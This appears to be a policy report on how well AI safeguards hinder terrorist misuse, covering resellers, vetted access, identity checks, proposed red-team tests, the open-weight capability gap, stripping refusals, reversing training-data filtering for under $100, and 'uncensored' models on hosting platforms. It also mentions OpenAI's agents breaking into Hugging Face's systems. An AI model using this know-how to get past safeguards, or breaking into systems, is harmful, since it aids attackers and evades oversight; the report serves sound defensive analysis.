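Resellers are a bigger gap. Some offer many developers' models through one account, which is convenient for businesses but also makes it easy to take a refused request to another model. A developer may see only the reseller's combined traffic, with one dangerous customer's questions mixed in with those of thousands of others. It can still refuse a request or filter an answer, but it can't link one customer's questions or ban that customer unless the reseller passes on a label for each customer. If the developer cuts off the reseller, the reseller's lawful customers lose access too.

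Some resellers check their customers carefully, while others ask for little more than a working means of payment. A developer's own strict sign-up checks make little difference if users can get access through these laxer resellers. AISI adds that access through an interface without some of the usual safeguards can create further weaknesses that are hard to fix. A developer could require resellers to check their customers and use per-customer labels. It has no such power over a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines, because that company needs nothing more from the developer once it has the weights.

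### Vetted access

Strict safeguards also hinder useful work. According to The Next Web, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. Developers can avoid some of these problems by limiting their models' most dangerous abilities to vetted customers.

Anthropic sells two versions of its most capable line. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that Fable 5 is the public version, with safeguards, while Mythos 5 goes to approved organisations with some cybersecurity safeguards removed. Around 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 when the government partly lifted its June export order, few enough for Anthropic to know who they are.

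OpenAI has done something similar with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other customers get a model that refuses more requests. The company admits its checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work that doesn't appear to involve cybersecurity.

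Vetting should stop almost any terrorist who applies in his own name, and most who invent a company. The remaining danger comes from approved customers' accounts. A developer that vets a bank may not vet every employee who has the password, and a login to an unrestricted model is worth more to a thief than a login to a restricted one. The thieves would mainly be professional criminals and hostile states, but a criminal could sell a stolen login to a terrorist group.

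The arrangement also relies on the safeguards in the public version, which has many of the same underlying abilities. Researchers at Amazon claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify exploitable software flaws. Anthropic said this had not given them access to the more sensitive functions reserved for Mythos, and that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The filter is useful against that method, but it doesn't show how well the model would resist others.

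Another risk is that somebody rebuilds a specialised biology tool from its published paper. In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether AI coding agents could do this, because success would undermine restrictions on the original tool. Vetting also doesn't stop ordinary military questions like those Boko Haram asked, such as how a motorcycle might cross a trench, because asking them would require no special access.

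### The dispute over identity checks

If vetting works for the strongest functions, companies could ask every customer for proof of identity. Klempner favours giving advanced abilities only to users whose identity the company has verified to some degree. He argues that people behave differently when they think somebody knows who they are, so even a loose check would deter some attackers. Checks would also make bans harder to evade, because a banned customer would need somebody else's documents to return.

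Tracing an account to its owner is most useful before an attack. If a company notices that a user seems to be planning a murder, a verified name and address may help the police find him. After an attack, the police usually know who the attacker was and can search his phone.

The privacy objection to identity checks is serious. People ask chatbots about illness, abuse, debt and politics, often because they would rather not ask anyone they know. A company that linked these conversations to passports would hold records that thieves and governments would want, so a dissident might reasonably stop using the service. Identity checks also exclude people who have no documents, or whose documents the company can't verify. Many of these people live in the poor or war-torn places where armed groups operate, but very few are terrorists.

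Identity checks on all users would affect some terrorists more than others. They would inconvenience isolated beginners and catch some repeat offenders, but an organised network could get past them with a supporter's passport. More careful users might switch to downloaded models.

Identity checks are easier to defend when they apply only to functions with a high potential for harm. The customers for these functions, such as laboratories and security companies, are used to proving who they are and few enough to check properly. For ordinary chatbots, companies could ask for proof of identity only after a serious warning sign, and an outside firm could check it without seeing any conversations. A court could then order the two companies to connect a name to an account. This approach would lose some deterrence, but hundreds of millions of people could use chatbots without proving their identity.

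### Testing against organised users

No published test covers all the layers together. The benchmark pilot asked single questions, AISI and FAR.AI measured the search for jailbreaks, and Klempner's company tested conversations. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes another benchmark, still under development, that will score chatbots on conversations with simulated users who are vulnerable to radicalisation. There is still no test with people who plan together, use several accounts and come back after a ban.

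An independent body could hire such teams. Each would have members in more than one country, a fixed budget and a few months to attempt tasks that specialists had made safe but comparable to real misuse. The teams would use live services with the advance agreement of the companies' leaders, but the staff who monitor accounts would not know which customers were testers. Other testers, with no experience of jailbreaking, would work alone, and a comparison team would have only web search.

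The most useful measurements would be the time and money each team spent to get a useful answer, how long its accounts survived, and how quickly it regained access after a ban. The body should also record whether companies recognised that several accounts belonged to one group, whether resellers noticed anything, and how many innocent customers the same safeguards blocked.

A refusal rate alone doesn't show how well a model resists a persistent group, which needs only one success. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, a group making ten attempts against a model with Astra's rate would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other safeguards around the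 model. But it shows why OpenAI's system card also scores Astra on whether it withstands a whole series of attacks, which is the right measure for an organised opponent.

The body would have to repeat the exercise, perhaps every six months, with the same tasks and fresh teams who could use any techniques attackers had learned since the last round. It would also need a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale that rates cyber jailbreaks mainly by how much ability each one unlocks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale compares that ability with other tools available at the time. This helps a company decide which weakness to repair first, but a score from 2026 would not be comparable with one from 2028.

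If organised teams needed more time and money in each round, even as they learned, the safeguards would be working. If only the lone beginners fell behind, the companies would be keeping out the less capable attackers and merely delaying the rest. Another team should use only downloaded models. Once that team finished the tasks sooner than the teams using commercial accounts, making the commercial services stricter would do little to further hinder organised groups, though it might still stop beginners.

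## How capable open-weight models are and how durable their safeguards are

A terrorist who cannot get what he wants from a commercial account can download an open-weight model instead. How useful it is to him depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and on whether the developer's safeguards still work once he has the weights. By most measures, the best open models of 2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The open models' refusals are cheap to remove, and in the best experiments so far, even the more durable safeguards cost less than $100 to undo.

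### How far open models trail

The best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines scores from many tests into a single index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. This method favours open models, because an open model counts as having caught up unless the older model scores higher in more than 95 percent of recalculations from resampled scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

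In April 2026, for example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models. The second reason matters less here, because a terrorist with an account cannot use an unreleased model.

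AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured only hacking ability. Testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge and others for an expert. They also had models attack simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On the networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

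Neither estimate applies to every skill. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal to a closed model from February 2026 at hacking, but to one from December 2025 overall. On difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent, against 92.9 for Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7 against 80.1. The science scores are close partly because the test leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Still, using an open model is probably less of a disadvantage for someone who wants technical facts explained than for someone who wants a long task done for him. None of these estimates measures help with explosives or biological weapons.

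Newer estimates of the gap are similar or a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning in September 2026, and of 6 to 7 months on hacking in October. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete. The hacking gap may be longer because two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat those advances.

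Two large releases have followed. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. By the company's own figures, it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (weights), according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report. Developers' own comparisons should be treated as optimistic. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have been in its training data.

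### The Kimi K3 evaluation

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot had put the model online on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes published a preliminary joint evaluation of the model's hacking ability on 23 July, and CAISI (2026) updated the evaluation in August.

The main exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave each model a foothold inside the network and left it to work. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

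A second test covered 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The best models gained the most serious kind of control, the ability to run any program, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 gained it in none.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, so the scores do not reflect what ordinary customers, who would face those filters, would get. Someone using Kimi K3 for the same work would have met very little resistance, even without altering the model.

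CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built-in attack path, so a success rate of one in ten would probably overstate the model's chances against a well-run company. But an attacker with their own copy of the model can retry as often as they can pay for the computing.

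Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reports. The evaluation came out four days before the planned release date, which left enough time to warn people but very little to change the model.

### Removing refusals

Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to requests and leaves its knowledge intact, so someone who removes the refusals does not have to teach the model anything. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that safeguards added late in training can often be removed with very little computation.

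A high refusal rate is much less informative about a downloaded model than about a hosted one. Mistral says that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6 percent of harmful requests across three standard tests, which it calls the best result for any open model. The company also warns customers that the protections in its own service do not come with the weights. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks. CAISI adds that people who run a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

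Stripping a model of its safeguards sometimes makes it worse at other things, as Hadley acknowledges, but this loss is harder to measure than how easily the safeguards can be removed. The two stripped models in his organisation's pilot complied with most or all requests, but that does not show how good their answers were. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, so the scores do not show how well a stripped copy would work. A modest loss of quality would probably matter little to someone who wants a single explanation. It would matter more in a long task, where small errors build up.

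### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker who removes the model's refusals then still has to teach it that material.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested training-data filtering on a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. It reports that the filtered model kept its general performance and withstood up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of hostile further training. Refusal training usually survives orders of magnitude less. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with suitable data could undo the filtering for less than $100.

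Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. Scientists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

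Filtering worked better as the models grew. Unfiltered models improved a good deal with size at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Filtered models made only about 36 percent of that improvement (the plausible range is 13 to 60 percent), but 99 percent of the unfiltered models' improvement on other proteins. The protection was uneven across virus families. One family accounted for about three-quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in basic ability to model viral sequences, and on mutations in some other families the model did almost as well as it would have without filtering.

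Further training on the missing data then restored nearly all the lost performance. The most expensive case cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing. The retrained models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was roughly a tenth or less of the gain from retraining.

By a standard rule of thumb, the repair took less than half a percent of the computing used to train the model. Undoing a filter might therefore cost much more on a large model. Epoch AI estimates that one leading open model from January 2026 took about a thousand times as much computing to train as the largest of these protein models. If the same fraction applied, undoing a filter on a model of that size would cost roughly $50,000 to $80,000. Nearly all of the forty European plots cost less than that, but a criminal gang could easily afford it.

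This is a guess about scale, and the evidence conflicts. Attackers had to repeat a larger share of the original training for larger protein models, which contradicts an earlier study of text models. All these experiments used models with less than 1% as many parameters as Mistral Large 4. An attacker also needs the missing data and someone who knows how to train a model, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some actors have neither. But one capable person can retrain the model and pass it to others.

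### Moonshot's attempt

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best recent example of filtering training data in a commercial release. Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training text and practice tasks while keeping its general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

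*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent, and an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5 percent. The filter therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. No outsider has checked the figures.

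By the same count, DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than V4.1 Flash without the filter, but was slightly worse with it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim, but that aim is modest, because a model just behind the best open rival can still be far more dangerous than anything available a few months earlier.

Two things help explain the small effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so filtering the added training data could not remove what Kimi K3 already knew. Hacking also relies heavily on ordinary programming ability, which the company wanted to improve. Filtering should work better where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and few customers need it, as in parts of virology. Even there, a capable model may be able to use a scientific paper that its user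 supplies.

### Resisting tampering and releasing in stages

Some researchers try to make a model's weights resist change, so that restoring a dangerous ability is difficult or ruins the model's other abilities. A related technique, unlearning, is meant to delete an ability after training. Maiwald and colleagues report that attackers can often reverse unlearning with a small amount of further training, and they consider strict data filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering complemented a safeguard added after training.

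Developers could also confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and remove that part before release. They would keep the full version for vetted users, including legitimate researchers, and release the other to everyone else. This would suit companies that already sell a restricted model to approved customers. But the largest model in the trials that Maiwald and colleagues cite had 5 billion parameters.

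Staged release gives testers more time but does not make safeguards last longer. Moonshot allowed 11 days between starting to serve Kimi K3 and the planned release of its weights, and 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is long enough for a quick evaluation, but testing tamper resistance and repairing the model would take longer.

Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which Tse and colleagues present as an example of staged release, went through more steps. After it became public, Epoch AI rated it the best open model at hacking. Epoch also found that it could turn Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Z.AI may have judged that risk acceptable, but the staged release did not keep this ability out of the published model.

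### How long defenders had

The progress from Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 gives a fairly clean timeline for one kind of ability, short hacking tasks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 as a closed model |
| 16 June 2026 | Z.AI publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, which does about as well on AISI's short tasks |
| 8 July 2026 | CAISI issues its report, which also finds the two models similar at hacking |

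Defenders had 131 days to look for flaws in their own systems with Opus 4.6, while Anthropic could watch for customers who used it to attack other people's systems. On the simulated networks, defenders had 204 days, because GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025.

In practice the time was shorter. Defenders did not know in advance when the period would end, and CAISI's report came 22 days after it ended. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, but its customers still have to install the fix. The ability also became cheaper to use. AISI estimates that a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

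Defenders can use open models as well. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week. Hospitals are a better test than Hugging Face of how well defenders would cope with terrorism, since a group that wants to cause disruption can choose the target that has been slowest to prepare.

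### What would settle whether safeguards can last

The most useful experiment would test a full-sized model's safeguards against attacks at several budgets. Moonshot already has the two versions needed, one filtered and one unfiltered but otherwise similar. Under secure conditions, independent teams could try to raise the filtered version's score to match the unfiltered one's. They would report the money, time, data and expertise they needed, and how much worse the model became at everything else. A budget of $1,000 would represent a lone attacker, $50,000 a cell, and $1 million a criminal gang. A biology version of the test would need harmless substitutes for the dangerous material.

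If the team with the smallest budget removed the safeguard, that would be enough to show that the safeguard was inadequate. If every team failed, the result would be less conclusive, because someone could later find a better method and use it on the published weights. Testers would have to retest the same weights every few months with any new techniques. The safeguard would have to hold at least until another developer published an equally capable model without one.

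## What model hosting platforms allow and remove

People have already altered models to stop them refusing requests and uploaded them to public platforms, so few who want such a model need to make one themselves. The companies that run these platforms can refuse an upload, hide it or take it down. They prohibit models made for certain harms, such as child abuse images or terrorist propaganda, but their main published rules do not mention general-purpose models altered to stop refusing.

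### What a host does

A hosting platform stores model files that users upload, gives each model a page with a description, ranks the models in search results and lets people download the files. Hugging Face, the largest, hosted 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026, according to CSIS. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, mainly hosts software but also has some models. Civitai specialises in image generation, and ModelScope is Alibaba's platform in China. Ollama keeps a library of models packaged for its own program, which runs them on the user's computer.

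A host may know which account or internet address downloaded a file but, unlike a company that runs models for customers, it does not see what the user later asks the model. Some companies, including Hugging Face, do both. Its *Terms of Service* distinguish repositories, where users store files, from services such as an API that runs models for them. If Hugging Face dropped a model from its API, people using it there would lose access at once, but deleting the files would affect only people who had not yet downloaded them.

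A service is easier to shut off than a published model, as an Australian case shows. In September 2025, eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, warned a British company about its "nudify" services, which people had used to make sexual images of schoolchildren. The services were getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and the company withdrew them there. If it had published the models for download instead, Australian users could have kept using their copies.

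### The written rules

Hugging Face's policy prohibits "Terrorist Content or Content that glorifies violence, suffering, or humiliation", as well as sexual content that involves minors or was made without consent. This wording comes from *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, a copy captured in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* includes a clause that also prohibits content that attempts to "generate malicious code". None of these clauses mentions models altered to stop refusing requests.

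Another clause comes closer to prohibiting models whose refusals have been removed. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Removing a model's refusals arguably increases that risk. Yet Hugging Face still listed thousands of such models in May 2026, so it evidently either reads the clause differently or does not enforce it.

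GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* (undated) bans projects that are designed for, or that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way", the use of AI to create child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda, or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, looking at how its makers configure and market it, what its documentation says and where it links. This is a sensible way to catch a model advertised for propaganda, but it would probably miss one advertised only as free of restrictions. The list of banned uses also does not include help with planning an attack.

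Civitai went further in May 2025, when it announced a ban on all models that depict real people. This rule is much easier to apply than one based on the maker's intent, because a moderator only needs to know whom the model depicts.

Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face's written policy does not seem to have changed since. ConductAtlas captured it on 22 August and had recorded no change by 21 October. Enforcement could still change without new wording, since the terms let Hugging Face remove content at its sole discretion. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the catalogue large.

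### How many stripped models there are

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models stripped by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The story also cites a finding by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, that models stripped by this method outnumber those stripped in other ways. No such count appears in NCITE (2026), the centre's account of a workshop it held for members of Congress in April 2026.

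If all 6,000 are text models, they make up about 1.6 percent of the text models on the platform. The 6,000 include copies, however. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), the best academic count, shows how much copying inflates such numbers. Lin and colleagues gathered 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms that uploaders use to advertise a lack of restrictions. They traced the models and training data each came from, and classified 11,598 as uncensored as of July 2025. About three-quarters of these were compressed versions, which take up less space and need less powerful hardware, leaving roughly 3,000 others.

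Lin and colleagues found 548 models made with the same method as the 6,000 counted a year later. They counted compressed versions separately, and the later figure probably includes them, so the elevenfold difference probably overstates how much the number grew that year.

Their definition of "uncensored" covers models that never had safeguards as well as those stripped of them. The most popular model on the list, a general-purpose model with almost 20 million downloads, never had any. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most popular, several of them ordinary general-purpose models, account for nearly half of that. The download figures are therefore weak evidence of demand for stripped models, and even weaker evidence of how many people are involved, since one person or automated system can download the same file many times.

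The "uncensored" label is not a reliable guide to a model's behaviour either. Lin and colleagues put harmful questions to a sample of 84 models they had classed as uncensored, and the models answered 69 percent without refusing. Comparison models with safeguards answered 23 percent. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports a similar figure, 19.2 percent, for unmodified models. If platforms deleted every model stripped of its safeguards, many of the remaining models would still sometimes answer harmful questions.

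All these counts miss models that people altered at home and never uploaded, models in private repositories, and files shared by other means. They also miss models whose uploaders don't say what they have done. Lin and colleagues found that a third of their 11,598 models had already spread to five other large platforms.

### What happened when platforms removed models

Hugging Face blocked a language model in the summer of 2022, before it had a content policy that covered such cases. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how a YouTuber trained the model on more than 130 million posts from a forum known for far-right hatred, then let it post there more than 30,000 times. The model's page on Hugging Face let visitors download it with one click or try it in their browser.

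Researchers protested, and Hugging Face's chief executive intervened after three days. He first offered to keep the model online if its maker added warnings and disabled the browser demonstration and one-click deployment. Staff eventually blocked all access. His compromise is still worth considering for less extreme cases, because it would make casual use harder while leaving the files available to researchers.

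Hugging Face updated its policy the next year. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) makes consent a core value and encourages users and repository owners to settle conflicts between themselves, with the company "intervening only when necessary". This can work when a model harms an identifiable person who is likely to complain. But a general-purpose stripped model has no particular victim until someone uses it to hurt people, and those people are unlikely to make reporting it to Hugging Face a priority.

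When Civitai banned models of real people, users copied about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Civitai acted under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had begun organising an archive in May 2025, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change. Civitai then gave the original uploaders a short time before it deleted the models. The copies were still up more than a week after 404 Media reported on them in July, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

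The payment companies got Civitai to change its rules without any new law, but they had no comparable effect on the platform where the models reappeared. Payment companies have most power over a business that depends on card payments from the users who want the disputed content. The notice period was fair to uploaders, who might have had lawful reasons to keep their work, but it also made archiving easier. A platform that wanted to remove stripped models would face the same choice between giving uploaders notice and making archiving harder. Michigan Public reports that at least one developer of software for stripping models is already preparing to keep it available if platforms take such models down.

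### What the law requires

Australia has put the most direct pressure on a model host. Hugging Face adopted its rule about pro-terror material after the Australian regulator eSafety raised concerns about compliance with the country's law, and the rule applies to account holders everywhere. eSafety announced the change in November 2025, although the policy is dated 10 April 2025. Hugging Face must now enforce the rule when it learns of a breach or risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

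The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosts to give people a way to report illegal content. A host that knows about illegal content and does not act promptly can lose its protection from liability, but the law does not require it to monitor everything users upload. Under a separate EU regulation, authorities can order a host to remove terrorist content within an hour.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material, including terrorist material, and take proportionate steps to reduce it. They must also have systems to remove such material swiftly once they know about it.

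These laws fit a bomb-making manual or a propaganda video better than a model. A manual contains the illegal text, whereas a stripped model might produce such text if asked, and might equally write a crime novel. Gorwa and Veale make this point when they describe models as both content and tools. A European or British regulator would have a much easier case against a model built and advertised to produce terrorist propaganda than against one that answers everything. Courts could take a broader view, but a platform probably doesn't break either law by leaving general-purpose stripped models online.

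### The arguments over removing more

Removal could make a difference because people find models through a few large platforms. Of the models Lin and colleagues identified, only about 8 percent, or roughly 900, had more than 10,000 downloads, which is few enough for a small team to review. Platforms could also stop promoting stripped models in search and rankings, even if they continued to store them. Another option is gating, which requires people to request access before they can download a model.

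Moderation has been light so far. Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face acts on uncensored models only after users report them, and that 16.5 percent of the models they found were marked "Not For All Audiences". They treat this tag as a sign that a model breaks the rules, but Hugging Face says it is meant to spare people violent or sexual content they did not ask for. If so, the tag does not stop someone who wants a model from getting it.

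Most uploaders do not seem to intend violence. Lin and colleagues sorted the models by their descriptions and found that 3,446 were for sexual role-play, the largest specific use, and another 2,369 were for adult storytelling. Only 413 mentioned offensive cybersecurity, which can include lawful testing, and terrorism was not a category. A blanket ban would therefore mainly affect people writing erotica or other fiction. It would also affect security researchers, and police who might use altered models to simulate attacks.

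The developer preparing for takedowns told NPR, the American public radio network, that AI models are tools and that limiting unrestricted ones to the powerful would entrench their power. The worry is reasonable, but it is a better argument against a legal ban on possession than against moderation by a private company, because users remain free to run a model that a platform doesn't host.

Intent is harder to judge. A platform can see what an uploader says a model is for, but a careful uploader will say nothing incriminating, and someone who downloads the model may have a different purpose. For models that never refuse requests, the best compromise would be to remove them from rankings and recommendations and restrict access to the most capable. Platforms should delete those that their makers advertise for a serious harm. This would preserve most lawful uses, although getting access to a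 restricted model would have to involve more than ticking a box.

### What removal would do to terrorists

The change would most affect a lone attacker with little technical skill. He might give up after a few failed searches, or return to a commercial chatbot whose provider could notice him. He might also download a file from an obscure site and infect his own computer. Hugging Face has its models scanned for malicious code, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, but a file-sharing site may not do this. If he persisted, though, he could ask for help in a forum and would probably get it. Lin and colleagues found experienced users on criminal forums teaching newcomers to build their own services from uncensored models.

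There are signs that extremists are interested in "uncensored" AI. Someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used it to research explosives for an attack, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit cited by Michigan Public. The claim may have been a boast, and it does not show where the person got the model.

An organised group needs only one member or supporter who can find a copy of a model. The group can then share the file on a memory stick, and nothing a platform does later will affect those copies. Removal might delay a group's next upgrade by a few days, or longer if few people copied the newest models stripped of safeguards before a platform deleted them.

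A platform could measure much of this by randomly assigning similar stripped models to four groups. It would leave the first group alone, drop the second from search, gate the third and delete the fourth. For several months, researchers would track downloads and look for copies on other platforms. Exact copies are easy to recognise by their digital fingerprints, but compressing a model changes its fingerprint, so the researchers would also have to trace where altered versions came from.

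Download figures alone would not show whether the measures had stopped anyone dangerous, so researchers could also recruit lone beginners and organised teams, as in the test proposed earlier for commercial services. Both groups would try to get a harmless stand-in for a stripped model working within a weekend, with some participants under the old rules and some under the new ones. The platform should also record how many researchers and writers lost access, and how long those who appealed waited to get it back.

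## What runs on consumer and gaming hardware

Someone who has downloaded a model still needs a computer that can run it. A good gaming computer can run models with around 30 billion parameters, which answer single questions well but are much less dependable on long tasks. The largest open-weight models need several data-centre chips working together, mainly because they require more memory than a gaming computer has.

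### Why memory sets the limit

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and the computer reads through the weights for each token. If the weights fit in the memory attached to the processor, a slow machine gives much the same answer as a fast one, only later. Otherwise, the machine has to keep fetching them from slower memory or storage, which may make the model too slow to use.

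The memory needed for the weights is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly use 16 bits for each weight. Rounding each one to 4 bits, a process called quantization, cuts the memory by three-quarters.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | What could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A high-end gaming card with 32 GB |
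| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | A desktop or laptop with 128 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | At least 18 data-centre chips with 80 GB each |

The last row is for a model the size of Kimi K3, the open model that British and American testers found could attack weakly defended company networks. At Zhang's price for an H100, 18 chips would cost $720,000. Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded that, but a typical cell could not. Hadley's Combating Terrorism Center article calls the model's size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because anyone with enough hardware could run a stripped copy and sell access to it.

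Real files are a little larger than the formula gives. Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter for a typical 4-bit model, rather than 0.5. At that rate, Kimi K3 would take up about 1.5 TB and need 19 chips of that size. The newest chips have much more memory, so eight of them can be enough.

The machine also needs working memory, mainly to keep track of the conversation so far. Epoch AI assumes about 7 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, and another 2 GB for the software. A 30-billion-parameter model would then need about 25 GB in total, which fits on a 32 GB card but not on a 24 GB one. At 20,000 tokens, which models that reason step by step can reach in one answer, the total would be about 34 GB, too much for either card. Some techniques shrink the working memory, but long tasks still use up a small machine's memory quickly. Higher memory prices would therefore make private use more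 expensive, even if processors got cheaper.

### What rounding and sparse models cost

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits barely affects its performance, and rounding to 4 bits usually reduces a larger model's performance only slightly. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that a 30-billion-parameter model lost less than 4 points on most reasoning tests at 4 bits, but a 4-billion-parameter model lost much more on a set of competition mathematics problems. Going below 4 bits risks larger losses. In *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026), a very small model averaged 61.2 percent across eight tests at 4 bits, 55.5 percent at 3 bits and 41.6 percent at 2 bits.

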